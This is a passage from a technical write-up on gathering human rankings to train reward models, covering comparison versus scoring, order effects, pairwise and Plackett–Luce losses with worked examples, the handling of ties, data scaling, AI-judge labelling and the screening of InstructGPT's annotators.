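The studies differ on whether people agree more with one another when they compare items than when they score them. Dsouza and Kovatchev found almost no difference, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.38 for scores converted into preferences and 0.40 for direct preferences. Zhao and colleagues found a clearer advantage for comparing, with agreement of 0.373 against 0.306 for scoring on the same pairs of paintings. When they turned each expert's judgments into a full ranking, agreement between the rankings was 0.795 for preferences and 0.697 for scores, on a measure where 1 means identical rankings.

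One reason was that the experts used the scoring scale differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5, and the share of their scores that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. Harsh or generous marking doesn't affect comparisons. However, the experts always scored the paintings before comparing them, so they knew the paintings better when making the comparisons. Comparing also took about 108 of the 115 hours of work, because each expert judged 612 pairs but only 50 paintings.

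Neither study settles the question for rankings of text. The students had deliberately vague instructions to judge "quality", while the experts had detailed criteria, and paintings are much quicker to compare than long answers. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) adds the objection that putting answers side by side can magnify trivial differences in tone or style. Its evidence comes from AI judges, so it may not apply to people.

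HelpSteer2-Preference shows that comparisons can reveal preferences that scores miss. After Wang and colleagues removed outlying judgments, preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores, partly because annotators scored both answers just before comparing them. But when two answers had the same score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

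The choice of method can also affect which model appears better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI judge's ratings and another on its rankings, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. They then measured how often the picked answers beat those of a reference model. When people compared answers directly, the rankings model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings model raised it by 5.3. When people scored the answers separately, the rankings model raised it by 4.3 points and the ratings model by 5.0. A developer who trains on rankings may therefore see a larger improvement when evaluating with rankings than with scores.

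### Order of presentation

The order in which people see items can change their judgments. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) describes an experiment in which 240 workers scored five items one after another, with two workers assigned to each of the 120 possible orders. Scores for different items were closest together at the start, probably because workers were saving the extreme scores in case something better or worse came later. The two weakest items scored lower the later they appeared, and the best item scored somewhat higher.

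InstructGPT's annotators also rated completions one at a time, so their early scores may have been too cautious. The final ranking should be less affected, because by then they had seen all the completions. Scores can also depend on the items an annotator has just seen. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator who scored texts for subjectivity noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next one seemed more objective.

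The layout of questions also affects how people label. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment in which people labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They marked 40.0% of tweets as offensive when both questions were on one screen, and 33.8% in a version with the questions in a different order. Similar effects may occur on a page with eight yes/no questions per completion.

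When answers appear side by side, people might favour one position. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They also gave the second answers higher helpfulness scores, which could mean that those answers were better. But they could see both answers while scoring, so the same bias could have affected the scores. Dsouza and Kovatchev have cleaner evidence, because their students also scored each answer on its own. The students preferred the first answer 43% to 37% and gave the first answers higher individual scores, so their preference probably came from quality. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators had almost no overall preference for either position, averaging −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3.

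The painting experts are a possible exception. Each chose the painting labelled A more than half the time, and one did so in 70% of comparisons. Zhao and colleagues don't explain this. The better paintings may have been labelled A more often.

None of these human studies showed the same pair in both orders, which is the direct test for order effects. Researchers routinely do this with AI judges, and find larger effects. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), AI judges kept their verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons when the order was swapped. They chose the answer shown first in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, and the answer shown second in both orders in 4.2%.

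Ouyang and colleagues describe their ranking page without saying how they ordered the completions. The usual precaution is to shuffle them. Suppose 70% of annotators would prefer one of two answers on its merits, and appearing first adds five percentage points to an answer's share. The preferred answer then wins 75% of the time when it comes first and 65% when it comes second, which averages 70% if the order is random. If a developer always puts the new model's answer first, that model gets the extra five points every time. Shuffling removes this advantage across the dataset, though position can still sway individual judgments.

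Shuffling the answers doesn't fully hide where they came from. In a study described in *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (2023), annotators saw four translations side by side in shuffled columns. They could still sometimes tell which source had produced a translation from patterns such as consistently leaving foreign names untranslated.

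## From one ranking to training pairs

Suppose an annotator ranks five completions, with A first, B and C tied for second, then D, then E. Five completions make ten pairs, and nine of these have a winner. A beats B, C, D and E. B and C each beat D and E, and D beats E. The tenth pair is B and C, which Ouyang and colleagues would have left out because they dropped ties before training the reward model.

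Each of the nine pairs becomes a record containing the prompt, the preferred completion and the other completion. The record omits the ranks, so the one for A over E doesn't show that three other completions came between them.

### The pairwise loss

To train on these records, developers need a rule for turning two scores into a probability. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two completions i and j of a prompt x, it is

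P(i beats j) = σ(r(x, i) − r(x, j)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(x, i) is the reward model's score for completion i, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each completion a 50% chance of winning. The higher-scoring completion's chance rises to 73% with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2 and 95% with a gap of 3.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that an annotator's impression of a completion is its true value plus a random bias, and that all these biases are independent draws from one distribution with a fixed spread. Taken literally, this means that every annotator is equally erratic, whether the prompt is easy or hard.

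Training consists of lowering a number called the loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to what the annotator chose. For one prompt, the InstructGPT loss is

loss = −(1/N) Σ log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l))

The sum runs over the prompt's pairs. In each pair, w is the completion the annotator preferred and l is the other. N is the number of pairs, K(K−1)/2, and log is the natural logarithm. Dividing by N gives every prompt the same weight, so a ranking of nine completions counts no more than a ranking of four, although it took the annotator much longer.

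The annotator ranked the wine stain completions A, D, B, C. Suppose the reward model scores them 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| Pair | Score gap | Probability of this result | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over D | 1 | 73% | 0.313 |
| D over B | 1 | 73% | 0.313 |
| B over C | 1 | 73% | 0.313 |
| A over B | 2 | 88% | 0.127 |
| D over C | 2 | 88% | 0.127 |
| A over C | 3 | 95% | 0.049 |
| Mean | | | 0.207 |

A model that gave all four the same score would have a loss of −log ½, or 0.693. The loss of 0.207 is much lower, but it is still above zero even though the model has the order exactly right. The model could reduce the loss further by spreading the scores further apart.

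If the annotator had put D above A, that pair's gap would become −1, its loss would rise from 0.313 to 1.313, and the mean loss would rise to 0.374. Reversing a pair always adds the gap between its two scores to its loss, and here that gap is 1. An annotator who contradicts the model's ordering therefore adds much more to the loss when the two scores are far apart than when they are close.

The training algorithm pushes the two scores in each pair apart with a force equal to the probability the model gave to the wrong result. This force is 0.05 for A over C, 0.27 for A over D, and 0.73 for the reversed pair, D over A. Pairs that the model already gets right by a wide margin have little further effect.

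### What to do with ties

After the tie between B and C is dropped, the remaining pairs still train the model to score both below A and above D and E. But they don't record the annotator's judgment that B and C are equally good. The model could score the two far apart, within the range between A and D, without increasing the loss, provided the other gaps were wide enough.

The simplest alternative is to keep the tied pair and count it as half a win for each side. The loss on that pair is then lowest when the two scores are equal. Another is to give ties their own probability. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes two extensions of Bradley–Terry that do this. In the Rao–Kupper extension, a completion wins with probability σ(gap − α), where the gap is its score minus the other's. The chance of a tie is the probability that remains after subtracting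 both completions' chances of winning. If α is log 3, two equally good completions tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. With a gap of 3, the better one wins 87% of the time and ties 11%.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The median share of ties was 21.1% among closely matched models, and ties became rarer as the difference between the models grew. Dropping ties therefore removes many of the hardest comparisons and makes preferences look clearer than they were.

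It is less certain whether dropping ties harms a reward model. *SoliReward* (2025), on reward models for generated video, argues that training only on wins and losses keeps widening the gaps between scores, which creates peaks that a policy can exploit without producing better videos. *RENEW* (2026) compared dropping ties with counting them as half a win in three puzzle environments and found small differences with no consistent direction. But its labels came from a program, and *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), which reports benefits from modelling ties, also had no human data that included them. Dropping ties is a defensible default, but a project that encourages annotators to use them, as InstructGPT did, then pays for judgments it discards.

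### Keeping a prompt's pairs together

When Ouyang and colleagues pooled the pairs from all prompts, shuffled them and trained on them one after another, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, fitting the training examples at the expense of its accuracy on new ones.

They explain that a single pass through the shuffled pairs repeats the same text many times. Each completion appears in K−1 pairs, so with a ranking of nine, the model trains on every completion eight times and on the prompt 36 times, at scattered points in the data. Each repetition produces a separate update and can lead the model to memorise the text. Making several passes through the data also quickly made the reward model worse on held-out examples, whereas changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by up to 50% made little difference. Ziegler and colleagues had also stopped after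 one pass because they feared overfitting.

The solution was to treat all the pairs from a prompt as a single training example. The model scores each completion once, the program computes the loss on every pair from those scores, and all the pairs contribute to the same update. In the wine stain example, D gets an upward push of 0.27 for beating B and 0.12 for beating C, and a downward push of 0.27 for losing to A. The net push is 0.12 upward, before the division by six. With shuffled pairs, the model would adjust to each of these three pushes at a different time.

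This also takes much less computation. Scoring a ranking of nine completions takes nine forward passes, or one run of the model per completion. Scoring its 36 pairs separately would take 72, because each pair contains two completions, though Ouyang and colleagues count each pair as one pass and so compare nine with 36.

Each batch, the set of examples used for one update, contained 64 prompts. A batch could hold at most 64 × 36 = 2,304 pairs, or 384 if every prompt had only four completions. Training the reward model on about 33,000 prompts took little more than 500 updates.

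Ouyang and colleagues say that accuracy on held-out data was "much improved", but give no figures. Avoiding repetition may not be the only reason for the improvement. In a shuffled pool, a prompt with nine completions has six times as many pairs as a prompt with four, and so six times the influence. Grouping the pairs and dividing by N also removes that imbalance. Whatever the reason, grouping is worthwhile for any dataset that stores one ranking as many separate pairs.

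### Training on the whole ranking

Splitting a ranking into pairs is not the only option. Ziegler and colleagues, whose annotators picked the best of four completions, used a loss that handles the choice in one step:

loss = −log [e^r(x, b) / Σ e^r(x, y)]

Here b is the completion the annotator picked, and the sum runs over all four completions y. (The published formula lacks the minus sign.) The fraction, a softmax, is the probability the model assigns to the annotator's choice. With scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the probability of choosing A is 64% and the loss is 0.44. The order of the other three doesn't affect the loss.

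The Plackett–Luce model extends this to a full ranking by repeating the choice. The annotator picks the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. For the ranking A, D, B, C, the probability is

e³/(e³ + e² + e¹ + e⁰) × e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰) × e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) = 0.644 × 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.313

and the loss is −log 0.313, or 1.16. A model that gave all four the same score would have a loss of 3.18, since there are 24 possible orders. With only two completions, Plackett–Luce is the same as Bradley–Terry.

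The 1.16 is comparable to the total of the six pair losses, 1.24, not to their mean of 0.21. The two totals differ because the pairwise loss treats the six results as independent. Six independent results can come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of those correspond to an order. The other 40 contain a loop, such as A over D, D over B and B over A, which a ranking can never produce. The pairwise loss still assigns these outcomes some probability.

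In theory, the whole-ranking loss should make better use of the data than the pairwise loss. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved a version of this in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. If annotators' rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, both methods arrive at the true scores as the number of rankings grows, but once there are many rankings, the whole-ranking estimates vary less and so need less data for the same precision. In simulations with 10 to 500 rankings, the whole-ranking method had the smaller error, and the gap was larger with nine completions than with four.

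The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, so training only has to find the weights. This is equivalent to training only the last layer of a network. InstructGPT's reward model also learned its features, and real annotators may not follow the Plackett–Luce model. The proof shows that splitting rankings into pairs wastes some information under ideal conditions, but not how much a large language model would gain from avoiding it.

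Later work has made the advantage look smaller. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) studied an algorithm that chooses which completions to have ranked next. They proved that longer rankings help it find good answers sooner, and that the main term of the guarantee is the same whether it learns from whole rankings or from pairs. In their synthetic test with up to five completions per ranking, splitting rankings into pairs did better. The final answers fell short of the best available by about 0.02, compared with 0.04 for whole rankings. They present their theory as an explanation of why InstructGPT's method worked, but they attribute the better test result to the way the algorithm chooses completions, which requires approximations with whole rankings but not with pairs. A developer whose completions are already ranked would not need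 those approximations.

Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) isolated the loss more directly in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*. They had an AI model rank three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by progress on a task, then trained reward models on the rankings, either by splitting them into pairs or by using Plackett–Luce. Across three tasks and three ranking lengths, splitting had the higher average success rate in six of the nine comparisons and Plackett–Luce in three. The largest difference was on pressing a button with rankings of five, where the success rate was 26% with Plackett–Luce and 7% with splitting. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but with five runs per method, the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for either one.

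Both tests used simulated or AI judges, so they don't show how well the two losses handle human mistakes. On present evidence, a developer has little reason to abandon pairs, which are simpler to handle and can be combined with data from projects that compared only two completions. A full ranking is still more useful than a single pick with either loss. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) proves that ranking the top few items in each set reduces the number of judgments needed to find a nearly best item, while picking only the winner from a larger set may not reduce it.

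### What a ranking hides

The ranking format rules out loops. An annotator who judged the wine stain pairs on separate days might prefer A to D for its detail, D to B for its usefulness and B to A for its chemistry. Asked for a ranking, the same person has to break the loop somewhere, and the data will contain three consistent preferences. This makes little difference to the reward model, which gives each completion one number and could not represent a loop anyway. But developers lose the warning that contradictions between separate judgments would have given them.

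A ranking also leaves out the size of the gaps between answers, so the reward model learns them from how consistently people prefer one kind of answer to another across many prompts. If annotators prefer one kind 90% of the time, the best-fitting reward gap is 2.2, and if they prefer it 60% of the time, it is 0.4. A trivial flaw can therefore produce a large gap, because nearly everyone will prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one.

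Where annotators have recorded how strongly they prefer an answer, developers can recover some of this lost information. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two methods. One replaces the all-or-nothing label with a fraction, and the other requires a larger score gap for stronger preferences. In the second method, the loss on a pair becomes −log σ(gap − m), where m is the required margin. With m = 1, a pair scored one point apart has a loss of 0.693 instead of 0.313, so training pushes the two scores further apart.

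Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) try to infer preference strength without asking annotators to rate it. Their method, *ResponseRank*, relies on people's tendency to decide faster when their preference is stronger. It sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the model to give the faster ones larger reward gaps. Sorting within each annotator's work prevents a quick reader from seeming to have strong preferences. In tests with simulated choices and response times, the method matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data. Response times for long completions will depend heavily on reading speed and length, so the reduction in data could be smaller with real annotators. The method can also infer strength from agreement between annotators.

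### How one mistake spreads

Suppose the annotator believes that hot water removes wine, and so moves C from last place to first. The ranking becomes C, A, D, B. Three of the six pairs are now wrong (C over A, C over D and C over B), and the other three are unaffected.

Misplacing a completion by n places reverses n pairs. At worst, a completion moves from one end of the ranking to the other, which reverses K−1 pairs. That is three of six pairs with four completions, four of ten with five, and eight of 36 with nine. In a longer ranking, such a mistake therefore produces more wrong pairs, but they make up a smaller share of the total. All of them push that completion's score in the same wrong direction.

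With scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, mistakenly ranking C first raises the mean loss from 0.21 to 1.21, well above the 0.69 of a model that scores every completion equally. The three wrong pairs push C's score up with a combined force of 2.56, while a correct ranking pushes it down with a force of only 0.44 because the model already scores C last. At these scores, almost six correct rankings would be needed to cancel the push from the mistaken one.

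The Plackett–Luce loss limits the damage from this mistake. Ranking C too high counts as only one bad choice, because C is then removed and the annotator's remaining choices are correct. About two and a half correct rankings would cancel it. But if the annotator had instead misread A, the best answer, and ranked it last, every choice would have passed over A until only A was left, and cancelling the mistake would take almost seven correct rankings.

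Separate pairwise judgments would stop some of these errors from spreading to other pairs, but not all of them. If the annotator had skimmed C and missed the words "hot wash", they might have noticed them when rereading C for the next pair, and only one pair would be wrong. But if the annotator believed that hot water removes wine, all three pairs would be wrong in either format.

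## How many rankings a reward model needs

A dataset of rankings looks far larger when counted in pairs than in prompts, so we first need to work out how much data InstructGPT had.

### InstructGPT's rankings in numbers

Annotators ranked completions for 51,094 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on 33,207 of them and kept the other 17,887 for validation, which checks the model on examples it has not trained on. Annotators wrote 6,623 of the training prompts, and OpenAI's customers wrote the other 26,584.

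The number of training pairs is unpublished, except that it was "an order of magnitude larger" than the number of prompts. Before the removal of ties, the 33,207 prompts would give 199,242 pairs if each had four completions (6 pairs per prompt), or 1,195,452 if each had nine (36 pairs per prompt). The true figure lies between these limits, and would be about 642,000 if all numbers of completions from four to nine were equally common.

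Even the lower limit overstates the number of independent judgments, because pairs from the same ranking are correlated. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for clustered data, which counts m results with an average correlation of ρ with one another as about m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent results. If ρ were 0.2, for example, the six pairs from a ranking of four would count as three independent judgments, and the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine would count as 4.5. InstructGPT's training set would then contain the equivalent of about 100,000 independent judgments if every ranking had four completions and 149,000 if every ranking had nine, so six times as many pairs would provide only 1.5 times as much evidence.

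Prompts can overlap too, since one customer may send many versions of the same request. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening with another and accepted at most 200 from any customer; the training set averaged 5.35 per customer. They also put all of a customer's prompts in either the training set or the validation set, so that the reward model could not do well in validation just by having seen near-copies in training.

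### What more data adds

For a simple task, a few thousand judgments can be enough. Ziegler and colleagues trained models to continue stories in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, using different numbers of human judgments, each of which picked the best of four continuations. Models trained on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 judgments did about equally well, and results got worse only below 5,000. In direct comparisons, people preferred the 5,000-judgment model to the 20,000-judgment one 48% of the time for cheerfulness and 47% for description.

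The results for summaries were less clear. Ziegler and colleagues trained models on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 choices. On Reddit posts, people preferred the 60,000-choice model to the 15,000-choice one 79% of the time, but to the 30,000-choice one only 40% of the time. On news articles, the 60,000-choice model beat the 30,000-choice one and narrowly lost to the 15,000-choice one. The researchers also report significant gains up to 60,000 choices on both tasks in ROUGE, an automatic score based on the words that a summary shares with a human-written one. But in their figures for news articles, the 15,000-choice model scored highest. Training runs varied widely, and the researchers could not afford to repeat many of them with human labels, so we can't tell from these comparisons how much the extra labels helped.

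Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 of their comparisons of Reddit summaries. Doubling the data raised the reward models' accuracy on validation pairs by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8.

Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons doubles the data three times, which adds about 3.3 points of accuracy. If the trend continued, another 3.3 points would take 512,000 comparisons. Tripling the data would help about as much as doubling the size of the model. The trend can't continue indefinitely, because people disagree and no model can predict all their choices. When trained on all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter model was already approaching the accuracy of a single human.

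Accuracy matters mainly because the reward model goes on to train a policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much better the policy's answers become as the number of comparisons grows. They found that the improvement is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, D)

where M is the number of comparisons and D is how far the policy may drift from its starting point, the quantity that the penalty in the third stage of training keeps down.

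The logarithm comes from treating training as a search for the best of many random draws. If answer quality follows a bell curve, the best of ten draws averages 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 averages 2.5 and the best of 1,000 averages 3.2, so each tenfold increase adds less than the last. A policy can pick out good answers only as far as the comparisons contain information about them, so more comparisons act like more draws. By this formula, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases the gain by about 11%, if the drift limit is loose enough.

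If D is smaller than log M, the policy can't make use of further comparisons. If D is much larger, the policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues saw this when they trained policies harder and harder against one reward model. The summaries first improved and then got worse, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to people's preferences. A developer who collects more rankings can therefore loosen the penalty a little, and has to do so to get the full benefit.

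To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of human annotators to label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, including when they added random errors to the labels. Random errors are easier to average out than biases that human annotators share, such as a liking for long answers, so returns could diminish faster with human labels.

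### Human datasets since InstructGPT

Public datasets of human preferences have not grown steadily, and most contain simpler judgments than InstructGPT's. Zhang and colleagues compare their Community Alignment dataset with the dialogues Anthropic released in 2022 to train a "helpful and harmless" assistant, and with PRISM, a 2024 dataset of 27,172 comparisons by 1,500 people. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, which covers 5,323 prompts. One of the newest, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), covers whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them.

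| Dataset | Year | What the annotator gives | Pairs | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training set | 2022 | A ranking of four to nine | 199,242 to 1,195,452 before ties | About 40 |
| Anthropic's dialogues | 2022 | The better of two | 169,352 | 115 |
| MultiPref | 2024 | The better of two, or a tie | 10,461, each judged four times | 227 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | The better of two, and by how much | 40,476 | Workers from two companies |
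| Community Alignment | 2026 | The best of four | 699,957, from 233,319 choices | 3,603 |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 2026 | The better of two, and by how much | 821 | 87 |

The number of comparisons per annotator has fallen. Anthropic's annotators averaged nearly 1,500, while the median for Community Alignment is 67. Zhang and colleagues built Community Alignment to record how preferences vary between people, which takes many annotators. A developer who wants one consistent standard can use a small team. Public datasets are also a poor basis for estimating how many comparisons large companies collect, because those companies keep most of their data private.

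For the smallest dataset in the table, researchers collected 972 judgments and removed 151 because of failed attention checks and other problems. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and favoured the same answer only 68% of the time. Because slight preferences were unstable, the researchers tested models only on the pairs where someone had called one answer "much better".

### More prompts or more completions?

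With a fixed budget, a developer can have annotators judge a few completions of many prompts or many completions of fewer prompts. Meta chose two completions per prompt for its Llama 2 models in 2023 to cover as wide a range of prompts as possible. OpenAI had earlier chosen four to nine.

Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches directly in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*. They took prompts from Anthropic's dialogues, each with two completions, and had other language models write two more for each prompt. They then varied the number of completions per prompt while keeping the total number of completions fixed. The table shows the average quality of the resulting language models' answers, as scored by a separate reward model.

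| Completions per prompt | 48,000 in total, 1.3B model | 48,000 in total, 7B model | 6,000 in total, 1.3B model | 6,000 in total, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.8 | 55.2 | 50.1 | 53.3 |
| 3 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 50.8 | 53.0 |
| 4 | 55.3 | 57.5 | 52.3 | 55.3 |

Four completions per prompt did best in every column, even though using four instead of two halved the number of prompts. In the column for 48,000 completions, 12,000 prompts with four completions each give 72,000 pairs, compared with 24,000 pairs from 24,000 prompts with two each. At the illustrative reading times used earlier, the longer rankings would also take about 9% less annotator time.

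The experiment's design favours longer rankings in three ways, though. The extra completions came from different models, so they added variety as well as length. Song and colleagues also trained language models directly on the rankings, partly to imitate the top answer, which is usually better in a ranking of four than in a ranking of two. A reward model doesn't imitate the top answer, so it wouldn't gain from this. Finally, a reward model ranked the completions, so the rankings lacked the errors people make when they tire or lose their place in a long list.

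*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), also using simulated labels, studied the same trade-off for test sets, which developers use to predict how good a policy a reward model will produce. With the number of comparisons fixed, more completions per prompt improved the predictions when the policy generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one. On a limited budget, this benefit soon faded as the number of completions grew. For policies trained with PPO, as InstructGPT was, extra completions gave no significant advantage.

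Developers can also have annotators compare completions of different prompts. An annotator might judge whether an answer about a wine stain answers its question better than an answer about leftover rice answers its own. In simulations with two datasets and six language models, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* found that such comparisons trained better reward models than comparisons within a prompt. The advantage shrank as the completions of each prompt became more varied. These judgments may be much harder for people than for the simulated annotator, since people would have to read two prompts and weigh answers to unrelated questions.

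A reasonable policy is to show three or four varied completions per prompt and spend the rest of the budget on new prompts. Three or four completions give most of the saving in reading time, and by the clustering formula above, with a correlation of 0.2, a ranking of any length is worth at most five independent judgments. New prompts also add new subjects.

### Choosing what to label

Some pairs of completions improve a reward model more than others, so developers can try to use fewer labels by choosing the most useful pairs. Ziegler and colleagues suggested this method, called active learning, in 2019.

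Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that the best pairs to label are those where the current reward model leaves it unclear which answer is better. Earlier methods mostly chose pairs where the gap between the two answers' scores was most uncertain. Suppose a model estimates the gap in one pair as 2.0, give or take 1.5, and in another as 0.2, give or take 0.5. The first estimate is less certain, but the gap is almost surely positive, so a label would probably just confirm the model's prediction. In the second pair, either answer could be better. Zhao and Jun's method selects the second pair first, and on real and synthetic preference data it needed fewer labels than existing methods.

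*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) reports a similar result for training in several rounds. Labelling the pairs with the smallest predicted gaps worked better, as did spending more of the budget in the early rounds.

This is compatible with the finding that close comparisons carry little information, because the two results concern different questions. When two answers are nearly equal, one vote is weak evidence about which is better, but many votes on similar pairs show that the gap is close to zero. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one vote gives p(1 − p) of information about the size of the gap, where p is the chance that the first answer wins. This is 0.25 for an even pair and about 0.10 for a pair with a gap of 2.

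That calculation holds only if annotators' mistakes follow the assumed model. On close pairs, real annotators may choose by length or position, or stop reading carefully, and many such votes would teach the reward model the wrong preferences. Close pairs also tend to take longer to judge, but *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* counted every label as the same effort. A method that halves the number of labels may therefore save much less than half the time.

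Developers who want to know which of two models is better should start with the prompts where the models' completions differ most. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured this difference using the probabilities that the models gave to their own words, and had people judge the most dissimilar completions first. Among the top 20% of prompts, this order produced up to 54% fewer ties than a random order. Clear wins identify the better model quickly, but a reward model also has to learn from close pairs.

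### Labels from AI judges

Nearly all of the experiments above on how to spend a labelling budget used a program as the annotator, because human labels would have cost too much. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which tests ways of choosing completions to compare, used a large language model to score each completion from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. The paper states that the aim was to compare selection methods at scale and cut costs, and "not to fully replace human preference judgments".

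AI models have also taken over much of the labelling for reward models themselves. For *RightDiff* (2026), a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters annotated pairs from four public datasets. It listed the differences between the two answers, wrote a rubric without seeing them, judged each answer on every criterion and then chose a winner. The researchers compared its choices with the datasets' existing labels, some of which people had verified, and discarded any pair where the two disagreed. This left about 109,000 pairs.

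*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed evidence on how many human labels are still needed. The researchers gathered 40 million pairs from public sources and used people and language models together to clean them. In the first stage, people verified the labels on a small set of pairs. The researchers trained a reward model and found the verified pairs it got wrong or was unsure of, then searched the unverified pool for similar ones. They retrieved eight similar pairs for each pair the model got wrong, but only one for a pair it got right with 90% confidence. Language models then labelled the new pairs, using human judgments on similar pairs as examples. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

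The second stage was fully automated. If the reward model's ranking of a pair matched the existing label, the researchers kept the pair. If not, language models judged the pair again. A second reward model, trained only on pairs that people had verified, provided another check. In all, the researchers kept 26 million pairs.

When Liu and colleagues tested an early version of their dataset with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncleaned pairs did not improve on the starting model. But training an 8-billion-parameter model on just 1.8% of the cleaned mixture, about 290,000 pairs, was enough to beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. They also got some use from the rejected pairs by reversing the labels.

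Liu and colleagues compared ways of cleaning the first-round data to see where the improvement came from. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score on reward-model benchmarks by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with using the models without examples. These results may be partly out of date, since Liu and colleagues suggest that weak AI judges were one reason for the small gain from language models alone, and judges have improved since.

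Human labels also varied in usefulness. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators label three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions, then trained a reward model on each set.

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and what to look for | 72.1 | 1.1 |
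| Also search engines, language models and a detailed protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the gain of 0.4 from unaided judgments may not be real. The gain of 3.2 is too large for that difference to explain. Annotators in the condition with the larger gain had to look up factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision. For prompts that involve facts or code, a developer may therefore gain more by giving annotators time and tools to check each answer than by buying more quick judgments.

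## The annotation team: size, selection, hours and pay

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. Some came through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and the rest through Scale AI, a company that sells labelled data. The same team wrote demonstrations for the first stage of training, ranked completions for the second and judged the finished models, so a habit or opinion they shared could affect every part of the project.

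### Choosing the annotators

Earlier projects had mostly needed people who could judge summaries, but InstructGPT's annotators would see whatever OpenAI's customers had typed. About 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model had sensitive content. Ouyang and colleagues wanted people who were good at spotting harmful completions and alert to the preferences of different groups, and they screened candidates in four ways.

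| What the candidate did | How the researchers judged it | Soft cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged sensitive prompts and completions | Agreement with the researchers' own flags | 75% |
| Ranked several completions of customers' prompts by quality | Agreement with the researchers' own judgments | 75% |
| Wrote answers to sensitive prompts that needed a nuanced reply | Average rating from 1 to 7 | 6 |
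| Named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech | Overall impression | None |

"Sensitive" covered anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent or political text.

The last criterion was self-assessed. For legal reasons OpenAI could not choose contractors by demographic group, so the researchers asked candidates which groups they felt comfortable identifying insults against, and tried to assemble a team that together covered many groups. But a candidate may feel comfortable identifying insults against a group and still miss many of them.

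Ouyang and colleagues did not apply the cutoffs strictly, but made the final choice by judgment, using anonymised results. Flexibility makes good statistical sense because short tests are unreliable. On a test of 40 comparisons, a candidate who agrees with the researchers 75% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 62% to 88%. The researchers did not publish the length of their tests or the number of candidates they turned down, so we can't tell how selective the process was.

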